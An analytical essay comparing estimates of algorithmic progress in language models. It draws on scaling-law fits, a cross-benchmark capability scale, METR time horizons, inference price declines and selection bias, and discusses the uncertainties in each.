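In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues gathered published errors on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, and tested 25 models themselves. They had enough detail to use 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law:

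error = A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a steady yearly rate. A newer model then behaves like an older one that was larger and trained on more text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so savings in N and D multiply. If better algorithms halve the parameters needed every 28 months and the text needed every 12 months, the computing needed halves every 1/(1/28 + 1/12), or 8.4, months. This matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate and means that the computing needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three.

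They left the floor out of the formula because their data were too poor to estimate it, but found that including it made little difference to the halving time. They also compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results they had held back. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

When Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, they estimated much faster progress after the 2017 cutoff than before it, and slightly faster progress after every other cutoff they tried. The data therefore show no sign of a fast start followed by a slowdown, though the test could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

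Compute still accounts for most of the improvement, and its share is larger in later comparisons. The table shows summed Shapley values for pairs of models. The RNN and the LSTM both predate the transformer.

| From | To | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

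Ho and colleagues think the percentages fell mainly because spending on compute grew faster. As with image recognition, the fall is not evidence that algorithms slowed down.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Prediction error has a drawback, which is that people mostly care about what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, uses scores on practical tests instead. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and assumes that

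score = σ(s × (C − D)).

The function σ is the same as in the image-recognition formula, and s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models evaluated on more than one test connect the benchmarks. Suppose s is 1 for every test and an old model scores 50% on an easy test whose difficulty is set to zero. The old model's capability is then zero. A second model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is about 2. It scores only 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 4. A third model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 4. The second model's results make it possible to compare the first and third models, even though those two were never evaluated on the same test.

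Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best matched 1,324 scores. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so they fixed the difficulty of one language test, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

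They brought in compute only after fitting the scale. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from compute alone. Each family therefore gives an estimate of the slope k, the capability gained per unit of log compute. They averaged k over three families, all generations of Meta's Llama models, then subtracted the part of each model's capability that compute explains and measured how fast the remainder rose among the best models. By the formula at the start of the first section, this means that models need about six times less compute each year to reach a given capability. The results across the three families ranged from no improvement to 50×.

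Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their compute, which are not always the most capable ones. Their central estimate for these models was 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

In the same figures, the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, and algorithms alone would have added about 0.30, so the algorithmic share is roughly 54%. Using each Llama generation's slope separately gives yearly savings from 4× to 20×, but shares only from 47% to 73%. The share varies less because it depends only on the capability units credited to algorithms, which range from 0.26 to 0.40 a year. To get the yearly saving, Ho and colleagues also divide those units by the slope and take the exponential, which magnifies the difference.

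### Ceilings that remain on the common scale

Stitching benchmarks together keeps a record going after any one of them is saturated, but each score is still fitted to a curve that runs from 0% to 100%. Suppose that errors in the answer key limit a benchmark to 90% and a model scores 88%. With a slope of 1, the formula places the model 2.0 units above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas a curve with the true ceiling of 90% would place it 3.8 units above. Results on harder benchmarks limit this error because the model's estimated capability has to fit those scores too.

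Few models do well on new benchmarks, so most scores on them lie near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. If so, the few models that score well on them may be rated too highly, and recent progress may look faster than it was.

The scale also depends on which tests people include. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model had changed. A single score also can't show that a model is stronger in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists scores from September 2026 on an index built with the same method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A researcher who used only coding tests would therefore date the latest advance differently.

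In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author of both papers, guessed that the compute needed currently falls about 10× a year when training after the main run is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That central figure is higher than either paper's estimate. With updated data, the central figure for the 2024 estimate is still about 3× a year, but the interval now runs from 1.5× to 64×.

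### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives models software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve relating each model's probability of success to task length. The length at which this probability falls to 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The time horizon has no maximum as long as testers can keep supplying longer tasks.

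In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used time horizon to estimate algorithmic progress. They needed to know how much the horizon grows with compute when algorithms stay the same, so they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In these families, horizon is roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.454.

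From 2019 to 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If the horizon scales as effective compute to the power 0.454, that growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year (3.3^(1/0.454)). Training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms. On these figures, algorithms account for 48% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute.

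Small changes in the input change the result a lot, because the calculation divides by the exponent before subtracting compute. If the horizon had doubled every four months, as METR found from 2024 onwards, the same method would put algorithmic progress at about 25× a year. That is close to the 20× that Ho and colleagues obtained using only the slope of Llama 3.1. Much of the gap between their estimate and this method's original result may therefore come from the years they cover.

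ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A 10% change in the doubling time would still move the estimate of algorithmic progress from 3.5× to somewhere between 2.8× and 4.7×.

A more serious problem is that each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon 15-fold, which the formula would count as a 390-fold gain in effective compute. Some of this error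 cancels if the exponent is estimated from models in the same range, but it is unlikely to cancel exactly.

### METR's shortage of hard tasks

METR's task set has since run short of hard tasks. By January 2026, the latest models failed relatively few of them, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even that larger set as nearly saturated.

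METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimates depend more on the shape of the fitted curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

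These problems came mostly after the 3.5× estimate, which uses models released up to 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending the estimate into 2026 with the same tasks could make a lack of long tasks look like slower progress.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer. In one open-ended task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Open-ended tasks raise the ceiling, but people have to judge the results, and changing the kind of task makes it harder to compare new time horizons with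 old ones.

### The fall in prices after hardware and competition

Prices measure a different kind of efficiency, the cost of running a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of completing whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate of algorithmic progress takes three steps:

1. Fit the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score, keeping only models that earlier ones had not beaten on both price and score.
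2. Use only open models. Any company can offer them, so competition should already have brought their prices close to cost.
3. Remove the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year.

The cost of using open models on difficult science questions fell 4.6× a year. Multiplying this by 0.7 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware gives 3.2× a year (90% interval: 1.5× to 6.8×). The result for competition mathematics was 3.3× (interval: 1.4× to 7.9×).

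The first step has a large effect. With all open models included, the estimate drops to 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science, which would mean that efficiency in science got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the restricted sample because customers tend to choose the cheapest model at a given quality, and many developers aim for something else, such as speed. The restricted sample makes sense for tracking the best available price, but it keeps the models that improved and drops many that did not, so it is a poor guide to a typical new model.

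The 3× average also combines very different rates. The cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band, before correcting for hardware or competition. The regression uses logits that assume a maximum score of 100%, so faulty questions could distort the comparison at the top.

### How much the agreement is worth

The estimates for prediction error, task length and prices are all close to 3× a year. Tadepalli treats the match between the estimates for training and inference (running a finished model) as agreement and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources, but the 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

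The central figures are much closer to each other than their intervals are. The table converts the training estimates into algorithmic shares, assuming training compute grows 5× a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Yearly gain | Interval | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 2.7× | 1.5–64× | 38% (20–72%) |
| Task length | 3.5× | 2–37× | 44% (29–69%) |
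| Common scale for benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 53% (0–71%) |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10× | 2–50× | 59% (30–71%) |

These intervals are so wide that central estimates of 3× and 10× would also count as agreement. Scher's method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gave a higher estimate of about 60× a year, although Epoch AI's review lists Scher's overall guess as 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×.

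The studies also share much of their evidence. Epoch AI's researchers led both papers by Ho and colleagues. The time-horizon calculation and Scher's both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and the common scale and the price study both use its benchmark results. The common scale and the time horizon also both rely on Llama 3.1 for a slope. A mistake in one of these inputs could move several estimates in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be.

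Training and inference efficiency can also change in opposite directions. Suppose a developer halves a model's size, trains it on 2.5 times as much text, and gets the same performance. The new model needs half as much compute to produce each word, but training it took 25% more. If training and inference efficiency improve at similar rates, the similarity is partly a coincidence, unless the same techniques improve both.

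### When better algorithms go with larger or smaller training runs

Even a large data set can give a biased rate of progress, because developers choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues assumes all models from the same date have equally good algorithms. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and outsiders cannot observe how much better.

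Suppose two developers release equally good models in the same month, but one has better algorithms and uses a tenth of the compute. A researcher who assumes they have equally good algorithms will conclude that using ten times more compute made no difference. The researcher will then underestimate the effect of compute and attribute too much of the improvement over time to algorithms. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the models that Rohin Shah questioned in Scher's data, may be examples of this problem.

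The bias reverses if the developers with the best algorithms also run the largest training runs. The researcher then attributes the combined advantage to compute alone and underestimates algorithmic progress. Either pattern is plausible, because rich companies can afford both good researchers and many chips, while a company with a clear lead in algorithms may not need as many chips.

Whitfill simulated the effect with the dates and amounts of training text in Ho and colleagues' data.

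| Correlation between algorithm quality and amount of text | True yearly progress | Measured yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 45% | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 93% |

The estimated sizes of the bias depend on how much algorithms differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Experiments suggest that the real bias could be larger. When researchers keep the algorithms fixed and vary the amount of training text, the exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so the fit might overstate the rate about ninefold. If this applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would lengthen from 8.4 months to about 6 years. With compute doubling every six months, algorithms' share of progress would drop from 42% to 7%.

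Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the smaller models in their data, but in the 2026 review Ho called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Slopes from a single family of models largely avoid this bias, because the algorithms are the same within the family. The estimates based on the common scale and the time horizon both use such slopes, and they are still 6× and 3.5× a year. This makes a ninefold overstatement less likely, although two or three families are limited evidence. According to Epoch AI's review, when Ho and colleagues replaced the family slopes on the common scale with an ordinary regression, their estimate rose from 6× to 20×. An error in this direction is expected if better algorithms tend to go with smaller training runs.

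*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates improvements that all developers shared from advantages specific to one developer. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, which gives an algorithmic share of 19%. But the compute needed to reach the same capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. If a leading developer had moved from the least efficient end of that range to the most efficient, counting the move as algorithmic progress would raise the share to 42%.

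### Gains that grow with scale

Even with a perfect record of every developer's algorithms, researchers would still have to choose how much compute to assume when comparing them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

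They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. They extended the two curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations and added estimates for improvements they had not tested. That amount of compute matches the 2023 trend for notable models but is far below that year's largest training runs.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Part of the total, on a log scale |
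|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

In the latest version of the paper, the two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the gain. At the much smaller scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20×. Compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year, or about 5.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2023. The algorithmic share is therefore 34% using the gain at 2023 scale and 16% using the gain at the smaller scale.

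The choice of older algorithm for comparison matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The algorithms don't change during the series, but the gain from them grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer. With compute growing 4.1× a year, algorithms account for 26% of yearly growth by the first comparison and none by the second.

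Ho and colleagues (2024), by contrast, credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3× to 46×), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a log scale. Their fitted formula allows the transformer's advantage to grow only slightly with compute, so later gains from the transformer can look like gains from new ideas. They did test formulas whose exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the formula they chose.

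The 352-fold figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and they extrapolated their curves across roughly five more orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

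Scale cannot easily explain recent progress, though. According to Epoch AI's review, models improved in the year before its publication with little growth in training compute. The review suggests that better training data is the likelier cause. Developers now filter their text heavily and add synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want. A gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. According to the review, the two models' designs differ far too little to account for that.

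None of these studies can fully separate better data from better algorithms. A developer who pays experts to write training examples needs less compute to reach a given score, and the methods above count that saving as algorithmic. This may be the right choice for estimating how far models could improve without more chips, but it overstates the algorithmic share when the question is how fast researchers discover better procedures.
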